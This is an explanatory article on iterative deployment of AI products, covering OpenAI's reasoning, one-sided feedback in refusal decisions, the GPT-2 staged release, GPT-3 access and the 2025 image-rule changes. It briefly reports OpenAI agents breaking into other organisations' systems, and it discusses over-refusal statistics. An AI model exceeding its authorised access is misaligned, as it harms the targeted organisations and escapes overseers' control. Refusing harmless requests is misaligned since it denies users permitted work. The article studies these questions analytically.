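# Iterative deployment of AI products: revising the rules after release, and the charge of lowering standards

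## What iterative deployment is and why AI companies use it

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing an AI system in steps and using the lessons from each step to change the system, its safeguards and its rules. Safeguards are technical or organisational measures that prevent or limit harm, such as filters, age checks and teams that watch for abuse. The phrase is mostly associated with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, but software companies have long released products early and improved them later.

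A company can loosen or tighten its rules after launch. When it loosens a rule, it usually says it is correcting excessive caution, while critics often say it is lowering its standards. People outside the company may be unable to tell the difference.

Staged release is the cautious version of the practice, in which a developer releases a model in increasing sizes, or to widening groups of users, and pauses between stages to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists staged release among the ways a company can reduce risk by choosing who gets access and how, along with controlled online services and licences that forbid certain uses.

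The alternative is to settle the rules before launch. A company would predict the likely harms, write rules against them, and release only a system that passed tests of those rules. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) traces this choice to David Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know how it will affect society. By the time they know, it is so entrenched that it is hard to change. One response is to get better at prediction. Van de Poel prefers to introduce the technology gradually, monitor its effects and adjust, an idea he finds in Karl Popper's "piecemeal social engineering" and Charles Lindblom's work on trial and error in government.

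Companies can combine the approaches by changing a product after release while keeping the procedure for changing it fixed. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) points to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices specify in advance how they will develop and evaluate later modifications.

### Three kinds of rule

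AI companies revise usage policies, rules for model behaviour and safety frameworks, and each binds somebody different.

A usage policy sets rules for users. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), for example, reports that OpenAI required users to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's approval, and barred them from generating hateful, harassing, violent or adult content. Rules for model behaviour set out which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse, and how. OpenAI publishes its version as the Model Spec and trains its models to follow it, with imperfect results. One common failure is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request.

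A safety framework binds the company itself. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards must be in place before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

How much a company can learn from a release depends heavily on which rules it is revising. A few weeks of public use may reveal a kind of spam that the usage policy overlooked, or a harmless medical question that the model keeps refusing. No amount of ordinary use will show that a framework's safeguards against biological weapons are adequate, because the event they guard against is so rare that its absence proves little. The case for learning by release is therefore much weaker for frameworks. OpenAI nonetheless treats its own framework as open to revision because, it says, particular safety methods become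 obsolete.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest statement of the reasoning. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as broadly capable as a person, to arrive in a single jump. If that were right, developers would get only one attempt, and it would make sense to prepare by treating today's weaker systems with more caution than they strictly need. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the one before. On this view, deployment aids safety because developers make the next system safe by studying the current one in use.

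OpenAI cited GPT-2, a language model it initially withheld in 2019, as an example of its former thinking. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at the company, disputed this account.

The case for iterative deployment depends heavily on the continuity claim, which can be true of capability but not of risk. A model only slightly better than its predecessor at finding software flaws might be the first one worth a criminal's time. OpenAI concedes part of this when it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

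In 2023 OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the good uses of a system or all the abuses. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had built its early guidelines around risks such as political disinformation, then found customers using its models for things like spam that promoted dubious medical products. This is decent evidence that release teaches developers something, although it comes from the company whose practice it supports. It does not show that release was the only way to learn about such misuse, or that the value of learning about it outweighed the harm from the spam.

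Schools, employers and legislatures cannot easily prepare for a technology they have never seen, so the last step in OpenAI's argument is that they need to encounter it gradually. This would hold even if the company learned nothing from its users. But gradual release gives society time to adapt only if new releases arrive more slowly than society adapts, and a company under competitive pressure does not set its release dates that way.

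OpenAI restated the case several times in 2026, with some changes. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, repeated that society and technology "co-evolve" and added that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy. He also committed OpenAI to starting cautiously under uncertainty and then relaxing constraints as evidence comes in, and he promised openness about when, how and why its operating principles change. These commitments are useful to outsiders, who can check whether a loosened rule comes with new evidence and a public explanation.

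OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) followed trouble with an internal model that could work alone for long periods. The company concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so tests before release need to be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back deployment. This deployment was limited use inside OpenAI, which is very different from launching a chatbot to the public, but the term "iterative deployment" now covers both.

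By November OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, Altman described the incidents as part of learning and said that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. The two positions are compatible. OpenAI had already acknowledged in 2025 that risks might one day become unacceptable even relative to the benefits, and that it might then release a system only to trusted users or in constrained settings.

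### What a refusal cannot teach

Another argument for loosening strict rules is statistical. When a model refuses a request, nobody finds out what would have happened if it had answered. The company's records look the same whether the refusal prevented a crime or blocked a novelist's harmless request.

Statisticians call this one-sided feedback. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, explain it with a bank that learns whether a borrower repays only if it approves the loan. Suppose the bank's early data make one group of good borrowers look slightly worse than they are, just below the cutoff for approval. The bank rejects them all, so it collects no more data about them and its estimate never improves. They prove that a learner who simply updates on the cases it has approved can stay wrong indefinitely, with losses that grow in proportion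 to the number of rounds. The bank tends to correct the opposite mistake, because when it lends to bad borrowers it soon sees the defaults.

The remedies all involve approving some cases that look bad. An early proposal, called "apple tasting", was to approve a few rejected cases at random, less often as time passes. Jiang and colleagues instead approve a borderline case when they are uncertain enough about it that it might be good. An AI company can do something similar by running a pilot that answers a small share of previously refused requests.

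A bank sees which of its loans default, but an AI company that answers a request sees a satisfied user at once and may never hear about a fraud that the answer made possible. The company therefore gets poor feedback on the requests it answers as well as on those it refuses, so we can't conclude that excessive leniency will correct itself.

Suppose that a model receives 1,000,000 requests on a sensitive subject, and that answering 10,000 of them would lead to harm. The company could refuse them all, refuse none, or write a more selective rule that blocks 90% of the harmful requests but also 5% of the harmless ones.

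| Rule | Harms let through | Harmless requests served |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Finer rule | 1,000 | 940,500 |
| Refuse nothing | 10,000 | 990,000 |

The blanket refusal prevents all the harm but also turns away 990,000 harmless requests. The finer rule allows 940,500 of those requests but also lets through 1,000 harms, so it is better than the blanket refusal if preventing one harm is worth less than about 940 harmless uses. Compared with refusing nothing, the finer rule prevents 9,000 harms and blocks 49,500 harmless uses, so it is better if preventing one harm is worth more than 5.5 harmless uses. Between those two figures, the finer rule is the best of the three.

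One crude joke about a politician probably does less harm than 940 harmless jokes do good. But the harm from working advice on poisoning a relative outweighs the benefit of 940 answers to crime writers, so the blanket refusal should stay there. Whether a blanket refusal is too blunt therefore depends on the subject.

The break-even point is also far more sensitive to missed harmful requests than to wrongly refused harmless ones. If the finer rule wrongly stops 10% of harmless requests instead of 5%, the break-even point falls only from about 940 to 891. If it catches 80% of harmful requests instead of 90%, the harms double and the break-even point halves, to about 470. A company reducing over-refusal can therefore undo the benefit with a fairly small loss of accuracy on the dangerous cases, which are the ones it knows least about.

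The number of refusals is a bad measure of safety for the same reason. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models identical biology research prompts and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. They also scored how well each model distinguished riskier prompts from benign ones, using Youden's J, which here is the share of risky requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. The invented finer rule would score 0.85, and a blanket refusal would score zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Because all the prompts were framed as legitimate research, a good score shows that a model can tell categories of risk apart, but not that its refusals prevented anything.

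Finally, the mix of requests changes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines one-sided feedback with the fact that a deployed rule alters what people do next. Once people learn that a model answers a certain kind of question, those with bad intentions have a reason to ask it. If harmful requests rise from 10,000 to 20,000, the finer rule lets through 2,000 harms and the break-even point again drops to about 470. Evidence from before the change would not have shown any of this.

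### The conditions for learning by release

The arithmetic also shows what has to be true before "release it and see" is a reasonable policy.

The company has to be able to detect the harm. If it hears about only half of the 1,000 harms in the example, it will put the break-even point at 1,881 harmless uses per harm, twice the true figure, and will loosen rules that it should have left alone. Undercounting always leads toward looser rules, and it is normal, since the victim of a scam rarely knows which model wrote the letter.

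The harm must also be limited. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 harms are each as bad as 10 harmless uses are good, and the last is as bad as a million are good. Together, the harms would cancel out the benefit of 1,009,990 harmless uses, more than the 940,500 in the example, so the blanket refusal would be better. A trial on 1% of the requests would most likely miss that one case and make the release look safe. Experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) said that staged release can help to find risks early, but that some risks appear only at scale, malicious users can wait for the full launch, and a trial without incidents may give false assurance. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that even a restricted, scaled-back deployment of a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model could pose extreme risk, in which case the trial itself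 could cause the accident.

The effects of a rule change can seem more reversible than they are, because the rule itself is simple to change back. A company can restore a filter in an afternoon, but it cannot retrieve a fake nude photograph that has already spread through a school. Van de Poel lists 16 conditions for responsible experiments with new technology. One is that harm be reversible or, failing that, that victims receive compensation. Others include monitoring, containment of risk and deliberate, gradual scaling up.

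The company also has to act on what it sees. Van de Poel's wording is "possibility and willingness to adapt or stop the experiment", and the willingness is harder to secure than the possibility when the experiment is a popular product. The kind of action matters too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued in July 2026 that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but is dangerous if they keep patching each symptom as it appears.

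Acting quickly is not always right either. Zhou and colleagues model a decision-maker choosing how often to replace a policy when each replacement might be worse than the one before. In their model, the best waiting time grows with the square of the noise in the evidence of improvement, so twice the noise means waiting about four times as long. They assume, however, that new policies are better on average, which critics of iterative deployment doubt, and that deployment does not affect the data, which is false when feedback is one-sided.

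### Who bears the risk, and who does the learning

Even where these conditions hold, the example adds up gains and losses that often fall on different people. The 940,500 satisfied users chose the product, while many of the people harmed by the remaining 1,000 requests may never have opened it. In medicine, an experimenter would need their informed consent. Van de Poel thinks individual consent is unworkable for technologies that affect whole societies, because it would be hard to identify everyone at risk and each of them would hold a veto. He proposes substitutes, including approval by a democratically legitimate body, a say for those affected, and a way for them to withdraw. A company that launches a product on its own authority gives its users at most a way to withdraw, and gives non-users none of these substitutes.

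The other main objection is that the company learning from a release also profits from it. The company sees the benefits promptly, in subscriptions and usage figures, but learns of the harms later, through complaints, journalists and courts. This can bias its conclusions even if everyone acts in good faith. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that Altman's 2026 principles also serve to justify OpenAI's business decisions.

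OpenAI's partial answer is that safety and commercial value often go together. Its customers strongly preferred models trained to follow instructions, although researchers had first developed these models for safety reasons. But in the same document, OpenAI accepted that what is good for a user may be bad for society, and gave automated copywriting as an example. The disputed rules tend to involve this kind of conflict, because there is little to dispute when users and society want the same thing.

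### Changing a rule and changing the standard

A company's safety standard is the amount of harm it is prepared to accept, and its rules are meant to keep harm below that level. The company can change either without changing the other.

In the same example, suppose the company accepts at most 1,000 harms per million sensitive requests. Replacing the blanket refusal with the finer rule loosens the rule without lowering the standard. If the company then lets the filter weaken until it catches only 70% of harmful requests, 3,000 harms get through. A company that accepts this has lowered its standard without changing the written rule. The standard also falls if the rule stays the same while the model becomes more capable and each harm becomes worse.

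Some industries have written safety standards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers may redesign a part as often as they like, and anyone can ask whether the new design still meets that figure. Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies had set limits on what a model may be able to do before extra safeguards apply, but did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The companies have a good reason for this, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to guide decisions, and Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability limits for now. They still want companies to define the acceptable level of risk beforehand, partly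 to prevent motivated reasoning later.

The closest thing OpenAI has to a public standard is a spoken statement. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Altman said the world should accept "bounded risks" that people understand, in exchange for the benefits and freedom that AI brings, but should not accept catastrophic ones. He would not give up those benefits for a world with no scams and no major hacks. Many people would agree with this position, but it sets no numerical limit, so a company could go from 1,000 harms per million requests to 3,000 without contradicting it.

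## GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019–2022: restricted release, then wider access

OpenAI's first big public argument about a release was over whether it had been too careful. On 14 February 2019 the company, then a little-known research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could nonetheless continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, and it set new records on seven of eight language tasks without special training for any of them.

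OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published a research paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It knew that other laboratories could rebuild GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

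Many researchers disliked the decision. VentureBeat reported at the time that critics, including François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, called it a publicity stunt. Outsiders could not fully check the results without the model. The Gradient, an AI magazine, published an open letter titled *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*.

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI gave no timetable in February. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second-smallest size and began sharing the two larger ones with selected partners. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a revision of the company's stance. OpenAI released the two remaining sizes in August and November.

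| Release (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Cornell University researchers, who asked people how credible they found text from each size of the model. In an earlier Cornell experiment, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the experiment measured the credibility of the model's writing after human selection.

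*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) presents the pauses as time to analyse risks and benefits before the next size came out. Three other institutions worked on the model with OpenAI. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. A group at the University of Oregon developed tests for bias. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after the model was retrained on a specialised subject.

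Detection was hard. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated in August that a usable system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. The gap matters because people write most text. If 10,000 of a million articles are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds finds 9,500 of them but also flags 49,500 articles by people, so about five flags in six are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one flag in eleven would be wrong.

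OpenAI also looked for misuse of the versions it had released. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", having found only some discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Developers had used the smaller versions for harmless tasks such as completing code and correcting grammar.

OpenAI learned almost everything it did about the dangers in those nine months from experiments by its own staff and its partners, who had access to the full model before the public did. The GPT-2 episode therefore only weakly supports the company's later claim that it can learn things from public release that it cannot learn in a laboratory. It better supports giving outside researchers early, limited access, which OpenAI was still doing in 2026.

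Researchers found that readers believed the text, extremists could adapt the model, and detectors were not good enough. In August OpenAI wrote that the research on persuasiveness had made it "generally more cautious", and that it might still change its plans if a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version gave it reason to. In November it released the full model, partly because its credibility score was only 0.19 higher than that of the 774-million-parameter version.

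Comparing each version only with the one before is a poor way to decide when to stop, because a company can approve any number of small increases without asking whether the total is acceptable. The November version's credibility score was 0.84 higher than the May version's. OpenAI had not named a score, a detection rate or a level of misuse that would have halted the release, so nobody could check the November decision against a standard set beforehand.

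Withholding GPT-2 was also becoming less effective by then. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some developers, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, adopted similar staged releases for their own systems, but others did not. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, recreated an open version and argued that secrecy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Other laboratories released larger models that autumn, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give researchers a complete test case.

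Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, later thought the caution had partly backfired. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) suspected that an ordinary open release would have led to fewer replications, because fewer people would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He also estimated that training a GPT-2 had become more than a hundred times cheaper since 2019, so any attempt to keep such models scarce for long would have failed.

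### GPT-3 and the waiting list

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back, unlike GPT-2, which it had published for download. A developer can cut off an API customer the same day, but it cannot take back copies of a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI (2020) gave this as one of three reasons for using an API. The others were that the API would bring in money for research and that few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves.

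Customers first had to apply for a place in a private trial, which in practice meant joining a waiting list. Anyone who then built an application needed OpenAI's approval before launching it. Reviewers asked who the users would be, how risky and open-ended the application was, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They were especially wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. They looked more favourably on products that kept a person involved, filtered the output or limited its length.

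OpenAI said it would cut off customers whose applications caused or were intended to cause harm, including harassment, deception, radicalisation and spam. It would also cut off applications that did too little to stop users from misusing them. Developers had to show that a product was safe enough before the public could use it. OpenAI also said it would revise its categories as it gained experience, to allow more applications and to draw finer distinctions among the worrying ones.

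By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and the model was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to VentureBeat. On 18 November OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in the countries it served. OpenAI (2021) credited "safety progress", citing newer models that followed instructions better, a free filter that developers could use to catch harmful text, and its own monitoring for misuse. It continued to review applications before launch.

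The same announcement that opened GPT-3 to more people also set stricter content rules. OpenAI prohibited sexual material, saying its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and said it intended to allow acceptable uses in some of the prohibited categories as its filters improved. It also banned political campaigning, malware and the promotion of self-harm.

Ending the waiting list did not lower OpenAI's safety standard if the filter and the monitoring stopped at least as much harm as the list had. This is plausible, because a waiting list mainly limits the number of users and does little to screen out dangerous ones. But OpenAI published no misuse rates from before the change and no accuracy figures for the filter, so outsiders could not verify the "safety progress". VentureBeat noted that researchers at Middlebury and Georgetown University had already used GPT-3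 to write radicalising text and disinformation. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to widen access, since the API brought in revenue and Microsoft, a major investor in the company, had recently launched a competing service selling access to the same models.

### The lessons OpenAI drew in 2022

Four months later OpenAI published its "lessons learned", by Miles Brundage and seven colleagues. They reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than the political disinformation it had prepared for. They described the medical spam mentioned above and users who role-played racist fantasies.

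OpenAI had listed spam among the misuses it feared in February 2019 and banned it from the API on the first day, but it misjudged which kinds of misuse would be common and what they would look like. The company acknowledges this by distinguishing misuse it did not anticipate from misuse it anticipated but "didn't expect to be so prevalent".

Clark explains that he and his colleagues had imagined an "evil OpenAI", an adversary with the same skills and resources as theirs. Few such adversaries exist. Most misuse came only after the tools became simple enough for ordinary people, and he thinks the most disruptive use of language models so far has been mass-producing low-grade content to earn money online. OpenAI had not included this in its list of malicious uses, and much of it breaks no rule.

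As a result, the company redirected its detection work toward the abuse it was seeing. It had been slow to act where it had no clear policy, and it said it had become better at revising its policies. It also built classifiers to recognise erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, because existing academic tests did not match the problems it encountered. It then used these classifiers to clean the training data for later models. It had filtered GPT-3's training data less thoroughly than it might have, because it had thought of the model as an internal research project.

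The best-documented change was to the limit on how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. OpenAI had initially set this limit because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot that let a few customers generate longer texts. The limit turned out to have little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be a greater danger.

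OpenAI questioned the cap as a company should. It had a specific reason for the cap, tested whether the cap served that purpose, and explained the result. Dropping a safeguard that does nothing does not lower the safety standard. But the test had one weakness, which was that the customers in the pilot had agreed to work closely with OpenAI, and a professional propagandist would be unlikely to volunteer for that. The pilot is therefore better evidence about everyday violations than about the influence campaigns that had motivated the cap.

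OpenAI gave no figures for its broader claim that its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one. The company wrote that its internal studies of social impact had "often raised more questions than answers", and that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. The figure of "hundreds of actors" includes only the people OpenAI caught, so it does not indicate how many it missed.

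### The dispute of 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 in making its case for iterative deployment. It wrote that it had treated the systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" because it then believed artificial general intelligence would arrive in a sudden jump. An earlier wording, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the caution "disproportionate".

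Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected publicly. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He added that none of this had depended on expecting a sudden jump. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, also reports his larger worry that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acts on them.

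The record from 2019 partly supports both sides, but Brundage has the stronger argument about OpenAI's motive. Clark told MIT Technology Review that year that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one such example. So the company was practising for more powerful systems. But practice is just as useful if progress is gradual, and the reasons OpenAI gave at the time concerned GPT-2 itself: how easily people could get coherent text from it, how soon others would publish something similar, and what misuse had appeared. Nothing in its 2019 announcements depends on a sudden jump.

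He overstates the continuity, though. OpenAI did not adopt staged release until three months after announcing GPT-2, and it used what it learned mainly to decide when to publish the next larger version. Iterative deployment in the full sense also includes changing the product and its rules. OpenAI began making such changes regularly with GPT-3, when it controlled the service and could see how people used it.

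### What the lack of observed harm can show

OpenAI's phrase "outsized caution" is persuasive largely because nothing terrible seemed to happen. There are at least three possible explanations for that: GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage, the slow release may have prevented the damage, or the damage may have gone unnoticed.

It is hard to believe that restricting GPT-2 prevented the feared wave of abuse, because the wave did not come even after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model. The nine months of restriction may have given society time to prepare, but the main defence they produced was a detector that OpenAI itself considered too inaccurate to use alone. Clark writes that all the misuses on the list did eventually occur, mostly much later and with much better models, which suggests that GPT-2 was too weak for them.

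Unnoticed harm is harder to rule out. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI could not observe them, so small harms such as fake product reviews could have been fairly common. A large disinformation campaign would have been more likely to be discovered.

Brundage accepts that, in hindsight, releasing the full GPT-2 model immediately "prob. would have been OK," as he wrote in a post quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. But he denies that this makes an immediate release responsible, given what anyone knew in February 2019.

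The absence of serious misuse can do little to show whether a cautious forecast or a relaxed one was right. Suppose a cautious observer had put the chance of serious misuse at 10%, and a relaxed one at 1%. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right, and then saw no serious misuse, should still give the cautious observer a 48% chance of being right, because the two had put the chance of that outcome at 90% and 99%. If the cautious observer had instead predicted disaster with 90% confidence, the same outcome would have cut the 48% to about 9%. OpenAI made no such prediction in 2019. It wrote that it could "imagine" malicious uses and was unsure of its decision.

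The absence of observed harm therefore doesn't show that the caution was needless or that it worked. Judging the decision fairly means comparing the downsides of the delay with the harm it could have prevented. At a 10% risk of harm, a delay that would prevent all of the harm is worthwhile if the harm would be more than ten times as bad as the delay. If the delay would prevent only a tenth of the harm, because other laboratories can copy the model, the harm would have to be more than a hundred times as bad.

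The critics of 2019 had their strongest case here. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Clark concedes another weakness: OpenAI had tested how convincing fake news articles were, but had not run a comparable experiment on impersonation. But the delay did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for a text generator, and some built their own sooner.

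Brundage's worry about the burden of proof applies beyond GPT-2. His phrase "overwhelming evidence" is stronger than anything OpenAI wrote, and the same 2025 document says that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize". But harm can fail to appear either because caution worked or because it was unnecessary. A company that treats every absence of harm as a sign that it worried too much will keep finding reasons to loosen its rules, even when its caution prevented the harm. Mowshowitz makes the related point that when capabilities are growing exponentially, a developer that waits for visible effects will respond too late.

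He also defends the GPT-2 release as a way to test a model "while still being able to turn the damn thing off", which misdescribes the release. OpenAI could hold back the next size but could not recall those it had already published. With GPT-3 it could withdraw access, so it could reasonably release the model on weaker evidence of safety. That is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence before publishing a model for download than before opening an API.

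## ChatGPT image generation, March 2025: looser rules and the charge of lower standards

In March 2025, OpenAI loosened several rules on the images ChatGPT could make. The same month, it described its handling of GPT-2 as overcautious. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, expected people to see the looser rules as OpenAI "lowering its safety standards" and tried to answer that criticism in advance. OpenAI published the new rules, its reasons and some error rates within three days, so outsiders can check more than in most such disputes.

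### Faces and public figures, 2022–2024

The earlier rules go back to DALL·E 2, a 2022 OpenAI program that turned written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI rejected uploaded photographs that contained realistic faces and refused to create likenesses of politicians and celebrities, to keep people from making deceptive content.

OpenAI relaxed its rules on faces twice in 2022. In June it let users share realistic faces of people who do not exist. The company believed by then that it could block pictures of public figures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*. In September it let users upload and edit photographs of real people, crediting "new detection and response techniques", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) reports. In its email to users, quoted by Gizmodo (2022), OpenAI also described their requests.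 Some missed trying out hairstyles on themselves, film-makers wanted to edit scenes with people in them, and a reconstructive surgeon had used DALL·E to help patients picture their results.

This evidence came from use, but it only showed the drawbacks of the old rule. Surgeons who find a feature useful will write in to praise it, but people who use it for blackmail won't report doing so. Verdict pointed to a different pressure, competition from the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which had fewer restrictions.

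The ban on public figures outlasted both changes. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a longer list of blocked names for the next version, refusals by ChatGPT, and a classifier that removed pictures of public figures after the model made them. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* reports that OpenAI publicly promised in January 2024 that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including election candidates.

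The ban seems to have worked fairly well. In *Grok AI’s New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*, Brewster and Rubinson (2024) tested three image generators for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. DALL·E produced false or misleading news images in 10% of their tests, Midjourney in 45% and Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, in 80%.

OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the presidential candidates before the 2024 election, according to *ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 image generations of presidential candidates*, NBC News Clone's rewrite of an NBC News story. Because feedback is one-sided, nobody knows how many of those requests were for propaganda and how many were for jokes.

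### The rules at launch

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI launched an image generator built into GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. DALL·E had been a separate diffusion model, a type that refines random noise into a picture. The new generator was autoregressive: it produced an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it could alter uploaded pictures, make images that looked like photographs, and follow detailed instructions, including requests for legible text. These abilities also made it more useful for forgery.

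| Subject | Earlier practice | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult public figures | Block every image | Allow, unless the person opts out |
| Physical traits | Refuse requests such as "make this person heavier" | Allow |
| Hate symbols | Refuse | Allow in critical, educational or neutral contexts |
| Minors | Existing protections | Stronger protections |

OpenAI still restricted images of public figures. It applied the safeguards it used for uploaded photographs of ordinary people, which were meant to stop violent, hateful and erotic images, among others. It also tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. It expected the looser rules to benefit education, history, satire and political speech.

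The rule on physical traits concerned edits that the model had treated as insulting. Jang's other example was a request to make someone's eyes look more Asian. TechCrunch tried requests of this kind for *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT’s safeguards around image creation*, and ChatGPT complied.

OpenAI began allowing swastikas and similar symbols as long as users did not "clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas". Because the new rule excluded only clear praise or endorsement, ChatGPT could make ambiguous images that it had refused under the old ban. OpenAI also became more permissive about borderline violence and about the line between bullying and self-deprecating humour, citing learning from real-world use as one of its reasons.

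OpenAI was stricter about children. It did not let users edit uploaded photographs of them, and promised to consider later whether it could safely allow this. To enforce the ban, it built a classifier that sorts uploads into photorealistic adults, photorealistic children and neither. In a test that included 1,113 photographs of children, the classifier recognised 97% of them, but only 80% of the images it labelled as children were of children. It therefore missed about 33 children and raised about 270 false alarms. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

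OpenAI was also cautious about artists, and had ChatGPT refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. But it allowed the styles of studios, and within days social media filled with family photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house. Ghibli's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is still alive, and many people would struggle to tell his style from the studio's. The artist Karla Ortiz, who is suing other makers of image generators, told Fortune (2025) that the episode showed how little companies like OpenAI care about artists' work and livelihoods.

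### What OpenAI measured

A request had to pass several checks. ChatGPT could refuse it, classifiers could block the prompt, and another model inspected the finished picture. OpenAI measured how often a picture that broke its policies got through, and how often the system refused a request the policies allowed. It ran each test with and without ChatGPT's refusals.

| Test prompts | Violating output, without chat refusals | Violating output, with them | Over-refusal, without chat refusals | Over-refusal, with them |
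|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Written by outside testers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Written by a model | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

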